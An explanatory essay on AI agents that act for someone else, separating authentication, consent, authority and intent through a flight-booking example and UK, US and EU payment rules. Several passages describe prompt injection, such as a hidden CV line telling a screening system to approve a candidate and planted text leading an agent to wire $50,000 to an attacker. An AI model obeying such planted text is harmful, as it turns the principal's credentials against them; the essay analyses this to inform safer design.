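# Authorised and Intended Actions of AI Agents That Act for Someone Else

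## How an agent can have permission and still do what nobody meant

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to choose and carry out actions for someone else, such as booking travel, paying invoices, editing files or sending messages. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal. An employee or a broker acting for a client is an agent in the same general sense. To act, an AI agent usually needs a credential, which is a card number, token, password or key that lets its holder act on an account or system. The agent also has a scope, which is the stated limits on what it may do, such as limits on the amount, merchant, time or resource.

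An action is permitted if it passes the credential and scope checks. Usually the principal also wanted it. Sometimes the principal never intended a permitted action, and someone has to decide whether it should still count as the principal's own. The decision also affects other people, such as a merchant who delivered goods against a valid payment and reasonably expects to keep the money.

Many consumers already use AI agents to research and buy products, according to CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers* (2026). United announced on 11 November 2026 that it was banning agents from making bookings, citing security risks and possible breaches of federal rules. The new contract clause, quoted in part in Schlappig's *United Airlines Bans "AI Agents," Claims It's To "Protect Customers"* (2026), covers such software "whether or not Passenger or another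 individual supervises or approves its actions". A passenger can therefore approve every detail of an agent's booking and still break the airline's terms. Other parties may care about things other than whether the principal approved an agent's action.

### One ticket, four questions

A traveller tells an AI agent to book a flight to Lisbon on Friday for under $400. The agent buys a non-refundable ticket for $385 with a one-hour connection, during which the traveller must clear customs and recheck bags. The ticket meets every limit the traveller stated, but it is useless because an hour is too short to do both.

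The idea comes from *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, an alert from the law firm Goodwin on payments made by AI agents. Lisbon, Friday and the dollar figures are illustrative additions. In Goodwin's version, the traveller could dispute the charge as unauthorised by arguing that the request implicitly required a ticket usable in the real world.

Four questions about the purchase need separate answers:

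- Was the credential genuine? This is the question of authentication: whether the credential is real, and whether its rightful holder or an enrolled agent presented it.
- Did the principal consent? Consent is agreement to a particular action, or to a class of actions, in a form that the relevant rules recognise.
- Did the agent have authority? Authority is the legal power to bind the principal. It is actual if it rests on what the principal conveyed to the agent, and apparent if it rests on what the principal conveyed to the other side.
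- Did the principal want this? Intent is what the principal wanted done when giving the instruction, whether or not the principal put it into words.

People often confuse these questions, partly because in ordinary shopping one click seems to answer all of them. Security engineers have tried to separate at least the first from the rest. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) point out that knowing which agent sent a request does not establish that the agent may perform the action for a given person or task. Shkolnikov (2026), in *Artificial Id*, takes a similar view of agents that keep running between tasks and choose their own next step. Such an agent's possession of a user's credential is, by itself, weak evidence that the user's delegation covered a particular act. Someone also has to show which agent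 acted, what the user delegated to it, and which part of the delegation applied.

Consent and authority are hard to tell apart. Suppose an office manager with a company account orders the wrong paper. The employer never agreed to that order, but the supplier can probably enforce it because the employer let the manager place orders. Whether the employer agreed and whether the supplier had a right to rely on the manager are separate questions that require different evidence.

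The first and last questions are easy to answer for the Lisbon ticket. The credential was genuine, and the traveller did not want a connection that no one could expect to make. Consent and authority are open to dispute because both depend on how much a one-line instruction covers. Agency law has methods for interpreting such instructions. Goodwin's lawyers expect disputes over details the parties did not address, since nobody can specify every contingency in advance. They add that an agent could make the traveller review the terms and conditions before each purchase, but this would remove much of the reason for having an agent as well as reducing the risk of a dispute.

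### Four ways for it to go wrong

The Lisbon purchase is one kind of failure among four, and the differences show up when the same trip goes wrong in other ways.

| Failure | What happens on the Lisbon trip | Credential check | Scope check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impostor | A thief buys a ticket with the traveller's card details | Fails, if it can tell the thief from the traveller | May pass |
| Broken limit | The agent pays $450 | Passes | Fails |
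| Missed purpose | The agent pays $385 for the unusable connection | Passes | Passes |
| Deception | A fake travel site induces the agent, or the traveller, to pay $385 for a ticket that does not exist | Passes | Passes |

Impostors do get through. Surapani and colleagues note that a static key for a software service works for anyone who has it, so the service cannot distinguish the intended agent from a compromised one. It is still a fact that the wrong party presented the credential, and a better check could find it. A broken limit is even simpler to detect, since a check only has to compare two numbers, such as a $450 charge and a $400 limit.

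Missed purpose covers much more than bad itineraries. *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* (2026), an article by the British law firm Ashfords, gives several business cases. An agent pays a genuine invoice twice after misreading an update. It pays an invoice that matches a purchase order although the company disputes the goods. Or it keeps operating after a change of model has altered how it interprets its standing instructions. This last case is awkward because neither the principal's words nor the agent's limits have changed.

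A third party can also use deception to cause an unintended action without breaking into the agent. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026), a paper on the security of agentic systems, describes attackers who manipulate the inputs that trigger an action, or who get a human to hastily approve a step that the agent has presented as urgent. The system's permissions cover the resulting action, even though it undermines what the organisation was trying to protect. Adding a human confirmation does not necessarily solve the problem, because the person giving the approval may be the one deceived.

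Ordinary access checks catch neither missed purpose nor deception, because they compare a request with a stored rule, and the rule usually does not include the purpose of the task. Surapani and colleagues point out that a permission to read files, for example, does not specify which documents the task needs or when the task is over. A user who writes "summarize and send the report" states a goal, and the model works out the operations. The reviewers call the distance between the goal and the operations a "semantic gap".

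One response is to write down more of the purpose. *Bounded Agents* (2026), which proposes a security scheme for systems of several agents, treats relevance to the declared task as separate from permission. Whoever starts the session declares an objective, the resources and action types that fit it, and any prohibitions. If the declared resources and action types are subsets of those in the agent's scope, the declaration allows only actions that the scope already allows, but not all of them.

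That would stop the Lisbon agent from renting a car. It might not stop the agent from buying the bad ticket, since buying a flight to Lisbon is directly relevant to the task. The traveller could declare a minimum connection time, but the next bad ticket would have some other flaw. People also sometimes want things outside the limits they set. This traveller might have gladly paid $410 for a direct flight, which the scope check would refuse.

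Bhatia and Neuman (2026), in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, think the problem is more fundamental than missing fields. A system can determine whether an action would follow the rules, and can confirm it afterwards by checking what the agent spent. But there is no formal definition of what the user wanted for the system to check against, and it cannot inspect the user's state of mind, even afterwards. Feedback is a poor substitute because the outcome influences it. A traveller may make a connection because the onward flight happens to leave late, and so not complain. The lack of complaint reflects luck and tolerance more than how well the action matched what the traveller originally wanted. They conclude that a system can only estimate intent, and should label its estimate as an estimate.

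They are right about automatic checks, but the point is easy to overstate. We can be confident that the traveller wanted to arrive without reading the traveller's mind. Goodwin expects disputes between users and agent providers to depend on what the user said, what the agent understood and what records exist. Such evidence can settle a clear case even when no software could have given a certain answer at the moment of purchase.

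### Aligned agents and confused deputies

Two older ideas from computing are relevant to this gap. The first is intent alignment. A system is intent aligned if it is trying to do what its user wants it to do. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, published this definition in 2018 and explained it in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP. The definition concerns the system's motive, not its knowledge or skill. An assistant who buys apples because they believe you like them is aligned with you in this sense, even if you prefer oranges.

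So the Lisbon agent may be aligned. It may have been trying to get the traveller to Lisbon without knowing how long customs takes. Or it may have learned to satisfy only the stated conditions, which would be a fault of motive. The ticket is the same either way, so an airline or a bank looking at the transaction cannot tell which explanation is right. A dispute is about one action rather than the agent's alignment, and even an aligned agent can do something its principal is entitled to disown.

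The second idea is the confused deputy, a program that uses its own valid access rights for someone else's purpose. Hardy (1988) named the problem in *The Confused Deputy*, using what he called a nearly true story from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare wanted its compiler, a program that translates users' code, to record statistics on its use, so engineers gave it a licence to write files in its home directory. The company's billing file was in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them gave the name of the billing file. Because the compiler held the licence, the operating system let it write to that file, and the billing information was lost.

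Every check worked as designed. Hardy traced the fault to the compiler having authority from two sources, its own licence and the user who ran it, with no way to indicate which it was using for a given file. (By "authority", Hardy means access rights, not the legal power to bind anyone.) His remedy was the capability, a single token that identifies a file and grants the right to write to it. The compiler would need a capability from the user to write the debugging output, and a user with no right to the billing file could not supply one for it.

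AI agents make the problem harder to fix. In a prompt injection attack, someone plants text in material that a language model will read, and the model treats it as an instruction. A job applicant might hide a line in a CV telling a screening system to approve the candidate. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (UK National Cyber Security Centre, December 2025), David C calls language models "inherently confusable" because they process instructions and data alike, as text from which to predict the next token. Designers could repair the classic confused deputy, but he thinks that with language models they can only make the attack less likely and limit the damage.

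Hardy's story closely matches cases where someone deceives the agent. It fits the Lisbon ticket less well, because the travel agent acted only for the traveller throughout. Capabilities would not have changed the outcome, since the traveller meant the agent to use that card to buy a flight at about that price.

### What payments add

Payments are useful to study because banks, merchants and customers were arguing over the gap between permission and intent decades before agents were software. People lend cards to relatives, give employees access to accounts and send money to the wrong place. Each dispute has an amount, a date and usually someone whose job is to decide it. The resulting rules use different tests. As Goodwin summarises the US position, a consumer who gives an agent credentials to make electronic transfers from a bank account has presumptively authorised the resulting transfers,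 even if the agent departs from what the consumer intended. For credit cards, the test is whether the person who initiated the payment had actual, implied or apparent authority. Under the state laws that govern wire transfers and commercial payment orders, the main issue is whether the bank followed an agreed and commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith.

A payment can therefore be authorised under one rule and not under another. Lawmakers may yet change the rules for agents. In July 2026 the UK government opened a consultation on whether agentic payments require changes to existing law on authentication, consent and liability, Ashfords reports. Unintended payments are easier to reverse than most unintended actions, since a bank can return $385 but nobody could restore Tymshare's billing records.

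Payment law also separates whether an action is sanctioned, meaning that it should count as the principal's own, from who bears its cost. The word "authorised" tends to blur the two. According to Goodwin, a bank's customer can be bound to pay for a wire transfer they did not authorise if the bank followed the agreed procedure. With credit cards, the merchant can bear the loss instead. A consumer may dispute goods that did not arrive as agreed, and in practice the merchant ends up out of pocket, although nobody denies that the consumer made the purchase.

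A principal can lose money even when no one has done anything unauthorised. Bhatia and Neuman describe a renter whose agent pays a holding deposit on an apartment, as instructed. The letting agency's software then demands the renter's full bank history and biometric identification, which the renter never agreed to share. A security monitor correctly stops the process, the application lapses, and the renter forfeits the deposit. Similarly, if the Lisbon ticket were found to be the traveller's own purchase, the airline could keep its $385, but it would remain unsettled whether the company that runs the agent owes the traveller that money.

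## What a valid credential proves

The Lisbon traveller's card was genuine, and the bank that issued it (the issuer) could probably prove that in a few minutes. How useful that proof is depends on what the issuer checked. An online purchase made by a person is the easiest case to start with, because most checks on AI agents are adapted from checks on people.

### From card details to a log entry

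When the traveller books the flight without an agent, the browser sends the card number, expiry date and security code to the airline, and the airline's payment company passes them to the issuer. So far the issuer knows only that someone has the card details. It may then text a code to the traveller's phone and compare what the buyer types with what it sent. Or it may ask for approval in its app after a fingerprint scan. The phone checks the fingerprint itself and signs the approval with a secret key, and the issuer verifies the signature. If every check passes, the issuer can approve the payment and log the time, amount, merchant, device and method.

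A correct code shows that someone could read messages sent to the traveller's number, and a valid signature shows that the phone accepted a fingerprint enrolled on it. The issuer infers from this that the traveller is the one using the phone, which is usually safe. But a partner whose fingerprint is also enrolled on the phone would leave the same log entry. If the issuer relied on texted codes, so would a thief who had persuaded the phone company to move the number to another handset.

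EU and UK law requires strong customer authentication for many electronic payments, to make the inference more reliable. Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI and the rewiring of payment regulation* explains that the payer must supply at least two independent elements drawn from knowledge (such as a password), possession (such as a phone) and inherence (such as a fingerprint). Two passwords would not be enough, because both are knowledge. The detailed EU rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018). The UK equivalent is the Financial Conduct Authority's *Technical standards on strong customer authentication* (2020), made after the UK left the EU.

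For online payments, the rules add a requirement called dynamic linking. The payment provider must show the payer the amount and the payee, and generate an approval code that is valid only for that amount and payee. A change to either invalidates the code. If the traveller approves $385 to the airline and malicious software changes the amount to $3,850, the code no longer works.

Dynamic linking therefore records part of what the payer agreed to, which a password alone does not. But it covers only the amount and the payee, not the dates, the route or the length of the connection. A good ticket and a useless one from the same airline at the same price would need codes linked to the same information.

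### When the customer denies it

Suppose the log is clean and the customer still says, "I didn't authorise that." UK law and US commercial law give quite different answers.

Under regulation 75 of *The Payment Services Regulations 2017*, the UK provider must first prove that the payment was authenticated, accurately recorded, entered in its accounts and unaffected by a technical breakdown or other deficiency in its service. A payment initiation service, which an AI agent might use to start payments from a customer's account at another provider, has a similar duty for its own part of the process.

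Even if the provider proves all of this, its record that someone used the payment instrument, such as the card, is "not in itself necessarily sufficient" to prove that the payer authorised the payment, or that the payer acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. A provider that alleges fraud or gross negligence must give the payer supporting evidence.

The wording allows a log to be enough in some cases, and the provider can add other evidence. For example, the provider might show that the goods went to the customer's home, or that the same phone made undisputed payments an hour earlier and an hour later. The likely reason for the rule is that the provider runs the system and holds the logs, while the customer can hardly prove not having done something. If the log were always conclusive, a customer could not successfully dispute a payment made by a thief who had passed the checks.

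A provider can agree with a larger business customer that the protection in regulation 75 will not apply, but it cannot make such an agreement with consumers, very small businesses or charities.

The US rule for business payments starts from the agreement between the bank and its customer. Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that the states enact, covers wire transfers and commercial payment orders. Under section 4A-202, which Arizona enacted as *Authorized and verified payment orders*, an order can bind a customer in two ways. The first is that the customer authorised the order or is bound by it under agency law. The second applies when the bank and customer have agreed on a security procedure for verifying orders. The order is then effective "whether or not authorized" if the procedure was commercially reasonable and the bank proves that it accepted the order in good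 faith, followed the procedure and complied with any written restrictions from the customer on which orders to accept.

A court decides whether a security procedure is commercially reasonable for the particular customer. It considers the customer's stated wishes, the usual size, type and frequency of its orders, the alternatives the bank offered, and the procedures that similar banks and customers use. A password alone might be adequate for a shop that pays three local suppliers but not for a company that wires millions abroad. A customer who rejects a reasonable procedure for one of its own choosing, and agrees in writing to be bound, generally cannot complain later that its choice was too weak.

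Section 4A-203 contains two exceptions. The bank can agree in writing to bear some or all of the loss. Otherwise, the customer avoids the loss if it proves that the order did not come, directly or indirectly, from anyone it had entrusted with payment orders or the security procedure, anyone who gained access to its transmitting facilities, or anyone who obtained, from a source the customer controlled, information that helped to breach the procedure. Whether the customer was at fault does not matter. In practice, the customer has to show that the leak came from somewhere else, such as inside the bank.

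The official comment on section 4A-203 explains that ordinary agency law is not much help with electronic messages, because a bank cannot tell from the message who caused it to be sent or whether that person had authority. The drafters therefore gave each side the risks it could best control. Banks must offer sound procedures because they know which ones work, and customers must supervise their staff and protect their passwords and systems.

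The UK rule treats authentication as evidence about whether the customer authorised the payment. Under the US rule, section 4A-202, an authenticated payment can bind the customer even if the customer didn't authorise it. The US rule makes fast commercial payments more predictable, but it suits a household less well than a company that can supervise its payment staff. It deals with who sent the order, while a genuine order for the wrong amount falls under a separate provision on errors, section 4A-205.

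Suppose a company gives an AI agent the login to its payment system, and an attacker plants text that makes the agent wire $50,000 to the attacker. The section 4A-203 exception would probably not help the company, however careful it was, because the attacker reached the bank through the company's own systems.

### What changes when software pays

Online card payments often go through EMV 3-D Secure, a protocol that lets the issuer authenticate the buyer during checkout. EMVCo, the technical body that maintains card payment specifications, publishes it. According to an article on agent payments by the US law firm FBT Gibbons, the issuer's server receives up to 150 pieces of data about the device, browser, location and behaviour, and scores the risk. The buyer notices nothing if the risk looks low; otherwise, the server issues a challenge, such as a texted code or a biometric check.

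An AI agent running in a data centre tends to fail the first stage because it has a data centre's internet address and produces no typing rhythm or screen touches. An unattended agent then fails the challenge too, because it has no phone to receive a text and no fingerprint to scan, and the payment times out.

These signals indicate whether a human is present, not whether the cardholder wants the purchase. A human thief's typing has a human rhythm too. The signals can also misclassify people whose browsing resembles an agent's. Akamai's *Identifying agentic automation* describes agent sessions as sparse and direct, often with gaps of two to three seconds between mouse movements. Most of the people its model mistook for agents had opened a page, clicked one link and left.

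One solution is to have the user approve each payment. According to Chargeflow's *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026* (2026), OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet on 13 November 2026 with a biometric approval, such as a face scan, for every purchase. Such an approval is good evidence that the user was present, but it removes much of the convenience of delegating.

Another solution is to authenticate the human once and let the agent rely on that afterwards. Solicitors Journal suggests three ways to do this within the existing rules. The provider could turn the first authentication into a token for later payments, carry out strong authentication when the user enrols the agent, or use an exemption for merchants the customer has marked as trusted. It is uncertain whether authentication at enrolment is enough, because dynamic linking needs a payment to link the code to, and there may be no ticket,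 price or airline yet when the traveller enrols a shopping agent.

Card networks have a similar difficulty. Their rules distinguish payments the cardholder initiates in person from payments a merchant initiates under an earlier, authenticated agreement. As FBT Gibbons points out, an agent that finds a new merchant by itself fits neither category, because the cardholder is absent and has no earlier agreement with that merchant.

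A credential that stays valid for months also becomes weaker evidence about any one purchase. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* gives the example of a consumer who lets an agent spend up to $300 a month on groceries. A fourth purchase may exceed the limit even though the credential is still valid. EMVCo is considering ways to identify the agent and flag its involvement in a transaction. It expects its work on agents to inform changes to 3-D Secure.

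### What an agent's signature covers

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, launched in October 2025, relies on agents identifying themselves as software rather than on looking for signs of a human. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* describes the basic mechanism. The agent signs selected parts of its request with a private key. The merchant reconstructs the signed text from the request it received and checks the signature with the agent's public key. If someone altered a signed part on the way, the check fails.

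The merchant, or a company that handles its web traffic, also has to check that the request is fresh. PPC Land's *Cloudflare partners with Visa and Mastercard to secure AI agent shopping* lists the checks that Cloudflare, one such company, runs. Cloudflare confirms that the current time falls within the signature's validity period and that nobody has recently used the same one-time number, so a thief who copies a signed request cannot simply send it again. It also reads a tag that marks the request as browsing or paying.

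The protocol has three parts:

| Part | What it covers | What the merchant can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Agent recognition | The request, its validity period, a one-time number and the browse-or-pay tag | An approved agent sent this request recently |
| Consumer recognition | Data for matching the user to a customer account | Which customer the agent presents as its user |
| Payment container | Payment data, including a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the card credentials | Whether the credentials match and belong to this request |

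Visa calls the first part "Agent Intent", meaning that a trusted agent has come to look up or buy a specific product. The term does not refer to what the principal wanted done.

Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol*, the project's public code repository, goes further and says that a merchant can verify that the agent "has the user's permission to act". That is only indirectly true. The key belongs to the agent, so the signature cannot by itself show what the user agreed to. The merchant must trust that Visa approved a reliable agent provider and that the provider dealt properly with its user. There is some basis for this trust. Chargeflow reports that Visa's rules of 24 October 2026 require agent providers to verify the cardholder's identity and obtain consent before storing a card or acting on payment instructions. But a merchant who receives a valid signature has seen neither the instruction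 nor the consent, and none of Cloudflare's checks compares the price with a limit the user set.

Kevin Gosschalk, who runs the fraud-prevention company Arkose Labs, says in *Most AI Agents Don't Say Who They Are* (Hinton, 2026) that a signature identifies the company operating the agent, "not who the user is or whether they approved the action". He thinks full verification also needs proof that a specific customer delegated the task, and a check that the session behaves like a real customer's. He is right about the agent signature alone. Visa's consumer data can also identify the customer, but it doesn't show that the customer approved the particular purchase.

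### How much agent traffic carries a signature

A valid credential proves very little so far. Hinton cites Arkose's *State of Agentic AI Trust Report*, which covers July to September 2026 and draws on logins, registrations, checkouts and similar steps at Arkose's customers. Only 2.3% of the AI agent sessions that Arkose considered legitimate carried a verified signature under Web Bot Auth, the standard for signing web requests that Visa's protocol aligns with. ChatGPT agent signed 78.4% of its sessions and was the only agent to sign at scale.

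If Arkose counted both figures on the same basis, they suggest that ChatGPT agent made up at most about 3% of the legitimate sessions. The low total would then reflect which products people used and whether those products sign, more than any technical obstacle to signing. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *AI agents surge on protected transactions, Arkose says* that Meta's personal agent Muse, whose sessions grew more than thirtyfold in September, appears on networks as an ordinary Chrome browser.

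The figures call for some caution because Arkose sells bot protection, its customers are not a representative sample of the web, and its own software classified which sessions were legitimate. Arkose also published only proportions. Agents were still rare, at about one in every 5,200 protected sessions.

Without signatures, businesses have to judge a visitor by what it claims to be and how it behaves, and both can mislead. *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that attackers posed as AI agents to hide 414,210 visits to one marketplace, during which they tested stolen passwords. Real agents are also often mistaken for attackers. Arkose rated 96.8% of sessions from a personal agent called Instinct as medium or high risk because it disguises its devices much as attackers do, but Arkose linked none of those sessions to an attack.

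Universal signing would fix much of the impersonation problem, but it would not catch someone using a genuine agent with a stolen card. Hinton asked Gosschalk what reveals such a purchase when it is made through Muse. "At the agent level, often nothing," Gosschalk replied. The signs are in the account's history, mismatched payment details and the speed of repeated purchases.

### The flight with perfect records

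Suppose the Lisbon purchase had the best authentication available. The traveller enrolled the agent with a fingerprint and a phone. The agent signed its request to the airline, the card credentials matched, and the issuer logged a $385 payment. These records make an impostor unlikely. They can show which agent made the request and whose card it used, and that the cardholder probably set up the arrangement.

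They would look the same if the agent had bought a direct flight for $385, if a travel site had planted text steering the agent towards the bad connection, or if the traveller had cancelled the trip that morning but the agent had not yet processed the message.

The authentication records make it hard for a traveller to deny that their agent made the payment, but they can't show whether the agent did what the traveller asked. Under regulation 75, a UK issuer could not rely on its log alone if the traveller denied authorising the payment. If a company's agent had instead paid for the trip by US wire transfer, and the bank had met the conditions of section 4A-202, the company could be bound without anyone examining what it had asked for.

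The best evidence for the traveller's complaint is the original instruction, which neither the airline nor the issuer received. The agent's provider may have it, but Hinton reports that Meta plans to encrypt Muse's conversations so that Meta itself cannot read them.

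## Consent to a payment and consent to an agent

A traveller who sends an AI agent to buy a flight agrees to different things with different companies. The traveller has accepted the agent provider's terms and given it the instruction about Lisbon. The airline has a contract to carry a passenger, and the card issuer has a request to pay the airline $385. Payment law mainly concerns the request to pay, and agreeing to use an agent does not obviously mean agreeing to each payment the agent makes.

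### How payment law defines consent

Under regulation 67 of *The Payment Services Regulations 2017*, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it, or to a series of payments that includes it. The payer must give consent in the form and by the procedure agreed with the payment provider. For a card, that might mean entering a PIN in a shop or approving the payment in the issuer's app. Consent normally comes before the payment, though the payer and provider can agree that it may come afterwards. The payer can also give consent through the payee or a payment initiation service.

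The UK rule comes from PSD2, the EU's revised Payment Services Directive. The UK regulations implement PSD2 in part, according to their *Explanatory Note*. Article 64 of PSD2 has the same main elements as the UK rule: an agreed form, consent to one payment or a series, and a right to withdraw.

Consent here means only consent to the payment. Regulation 67 does not require the payer to have understood the purchase or wanted the goods. Someone who is talked into a bank transfer by a fraudster has usually consented to it, which is why the crime is called "authorised push payment" fraud in Britain. Consent must also take a form that the bank recognises. A customer who tells a friend "yes, pay him" has agreed in the ordinary sense, but probably not in such a form.

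A payer can withdraw consent to a single payment until the order becomes irrevocable. The payer can withdraw consent to a series of payments at any time, with some exceptions for payments close to their due date. Later payments in the series are then unauthorised. Regulation 67 does not specify whom the payer has to tell. If the traveller cancels by messaging the agent, the issuer will not know unless the agent or its provider passes the message on.

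### Can one instruction cover later payments?

There is a good textual argument that consent to an agent can count as consent to the payments it makes. Regulation 67 allows consent in advance and consent to a series of payments, and it lets the payer and the provider agree on the form. A bank could therefore agree with a customer that a request from the customer's enrolled agent counts as consent. People already pay for electricity by direct debit without approving each bill, even though the amount changes. The right to withdraw consent gives payers some continuing control.

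The UK government's *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026) proposes extending this model through a new right of access for variable recurring payments, which are repeated bank payments whose amount and timing can change. A bank might have to let a payment initiation service lodge a mandate for a series of payments if the service asks.

The argument against treating an agent's payments as a series is that a direct debit customer knows who will be paid and roughly what for, while someone who tells an agent to "handle my travel this year" knows neither. Regulation 67 does not define a series, but payments to unknown merchants for unknown things have little in common except the agent that made them. If sharing an agent is enough to make them a series, the payer has consented to any payment the agent makes, and the consent requirement hardly restricts anything.

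When an agent pays through a payment initiation service, regulation 69 places duties on the payer's bank if the payer has given "explicit consent" under regulation 67. A one-line instruction that mentions neither the payee nor the price is hard to call explicit consent.

The form of the Lisbon instruction may also be a problem, because the traveller typed it into the agent provider's chat window and the issuer may never have agreed to treat such messages as consent. The issuer could fix this by changing its terms. But if the new terms treated every request from an agent as the customer's consent, the issuer would be able to decide through its own wording what customers have agreed to.

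Or the agent might give consent on the payer's behalf when it finds something to buy, much as an employee approves invoices for a company. The question would then be about the agent's authority.

Standing consent seems most defensible when an outsider could tell which payments it covers, as they could with "Groceries from these two shops, up to $300 a month" but not with "Handle my travel this year". The Lisbon instruction is somewhere between the two, because it covers one purchase with a destination, a day and a maximum price, but doesn't specify an airline.

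In question 15 of its consultation, HM Treasury, the finance ministry, asks whether rules including those on consent need updating for agentic payments. The government accepts that the 2017 regulations predate these agents and "may not fully facilitate" their use. It has already committed to begin revoking the regulations on strong customer authentication, so that the Financial Conduct Authority can write rules that focus more on outcomes. It plans to make any wider changes through secondary legislation and to give details after the consultation.

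### Amazon's in-app purchases

A US court has considered a case in which Amazon treated access to an account as agreement to pay. In November 2011 Amazon began disclosing that customers could make purchases inside apps from its Appstore, many of them aimed at children, according to the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth. Before installation, an app's page showed either "FREE" or a price, according to Olshan's *Summary Judgment Granted Against Amazon for In-App Charges Incurred by Children*. Once the account holder had installed the app, anyone using the device could run up charges inside it. Some charges were 99 cents and others as much as $99.99, according to EdWeek Market Brief's *Amazon Faces Judgment in Case Over In-App Fees for Children*.

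Kelley Drye's *Federal Court Finds Amazon Liable for Kids’ In-App Purchases* describes how Amazon added password checks in stages. From February 2013 it asked for a password more often, but only if a purchase cost more than $20, came within five minutes of the first one, or was made with parental controls on. With the controls off, a child could apparently have made two $19.99 purchases six minutes apart without seeing a prompt. Entering the password often authorised further purchases for the next hour, so a parent who typed it for one item could unknowingly have paid for several. Over the following months Amazon added a notice about in-app purchasing to apps' description pages and required a password for every first-time in-app purchase.

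The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, sued Amazon in July 2014. On 26 April 2016, in *FTC v. Amazon*, Judge John Coughenour of the federal court for the Western District of Washington held that Amazon had acted unfairly by billing account holders for children's purchases without the account holders' express informed consent, as the law firm Proskauer (2016) reports. He decided liability by summary judgment, meaning the important facts were clear enough that no trial was needed.

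To decide whether a practice is unfair, a US court asks whether it causes substantial injury, whether consumers could reasonably avoid that injury, and whether benefits outweigh it. In the Amazon case, the evidence included what the app pages disclosed, when Amazon asked for passwords, and thousands of customer complaints. Such evidence can establish a lack of consent without an inquiry into what each parent was thinking, because a parent who had no reason to expect a charge could hardly have agreed to it.

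Amazon argued that customers prefer a seamless experience, so not requiring a password was a benefit. The judge disagreed and, according to the FTC, emphasised that a company can streamline purchases and still obtain informed consent, and described Amazon's password prompts as "somewhat unpredictable". But he refused the FTC's request for an injunction because he saw no real danger that Amazon would repeat the violation.

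The case ended about a year later, and Amazon was due to refund up to $70 million, according to the law firm Davis+Gilbert. Apple had settled similar claims in 2014 by agreeing to refund $32.5 million. Under the Apple settlement, customers could consent to future charges in advance, as long as they could withdraw that consent at any time.

The Amazon ruling concerned unfair billing, so it does not decide when a card payment or bank transfer is authorised. A child playing a game also differs from an agent that someone has asked to shop. Many parents did not know that purchases were possible, whereas the Lisbon traveller requested one. The Amazon case is more like that of an agent provider that switches on purchasing by default, mentions it deep in its terms, and later relies on the user's valid login.

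According to ABA Journal's *Judge says Amazon must refund parents for in-app purchases made by children*, Judge Coughenour defined the unfair charges as those made "without express, informed authorization". By that standard, entering a password is evidence of consent only to the charges the password holder knew it would cover.

### From approving everything to approving nothing

ChatGPT Wallet is near the cautious end of the range because it requires a biometric check for every purchase. It launched first for ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the US, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026). Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026) describes the process. The user adds a card once, then before each purchase reviews the items, the total and the chosen card, and approves with a face or fingerprint scan. This creates a record of what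 the user authorised. The card network then supplies a token, a substitute card number with its own security code and expiry date, so neither the agent nor the merchant receives the real card details.

Each of these approvals covers one purchase, whereas entering an Amazon password could allow purchases for an hour. OpenAI thinks users will eventually delegate purchases within spending limits, categories or time periods instead of approving each one, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Letting AI Agents Pay for Purchases* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that Visa also expects most agent purchases to need a person's approval at first. Visa's plans for ChatGPT combine approvals with spending limits and a list of OpenAI-approved merchants, according to Global News.

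The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a regulation proposed on 11 November 2026, would let consumers choose their own place on this range. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), an article by the law firm William Fry, explains Article 26, which applies to businesses that offer consumers software capable of concluding contracts for them. On first use, the consumer would have to choose expressly between three settings:

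- confirm every contract the agent proposes;
- confirm only certain contracts, using criteria the consumer sets, such as a maximum price;
- confirm none of them.

The consumer could change the setting at any time. According to Dolejš in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, a Czech report on the proposal, the business would have to confirm the choice on a durable medium, meaning something the consumer can keep, such as an email. Dolejš adds that the agent would have to show basic information, including the price and the merchant's identity, before asking for confirmation.

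Article 26 also requires the agent to disclose any conflict of interest its provider has involving the merchant, including payment for proposing a contract, and to get the consumer's confirmation, whatever setting the consumer chose. If the traveller has chosen to confirm nothing, but the agent's provider earns a commission from the airline, the agent would still have to disclose the commission and ask before buying the $385 ticket. A provider funded only by subscriptions, with no other conflict, could let its agent buy the ticket without asking.

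Christoph Busch, a law professor at Osnabrück, says in *Digitalregeln* (Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, 2026) that the rules on shopping agents are meant to keep consumers in control of automated purchases. The Commission's impact assessment draws on his work, as Dolejš notes, so he is not a detached observer. But the rule does address a real weakness in standing consent, because someone who agrees to let an agent choose probably assumes that nobody is paying it to prefer a particular airline.

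The proposal is not yet law, and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, still have to take positions on it. It would apply 12 months after entering into force. The Commission could impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover for certain cross-border infringements, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

Article 26 would leave gaps even if it passes. It deals with contracts between consumers and merchants, so the payment provider would still need consent in the form its own terms recognise. And when an agent buys without the consumer's confirmation, only software reads the merchant's page before the purchase. Existing EU law protects consumers from interfaces designed to manipulate them, but the think tank CERRE points out that it doesn't protect agents in the same way.

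### Approving without reading

Consent is vague if a person confirms nothing, but asking them to confirm everything is also a problem, because people get used to saying yes. The Law Commission of Ontario (2025) observes that hardly a day passes without consumers having to click, tap or otherwise confirm "I ACCEPT" for some online product or service. It was writing about terms of service, which are long and which consumers usually cannot change. The comparison with payments is limited, because a purchase screen with an item, a price and a card is much easier to read.

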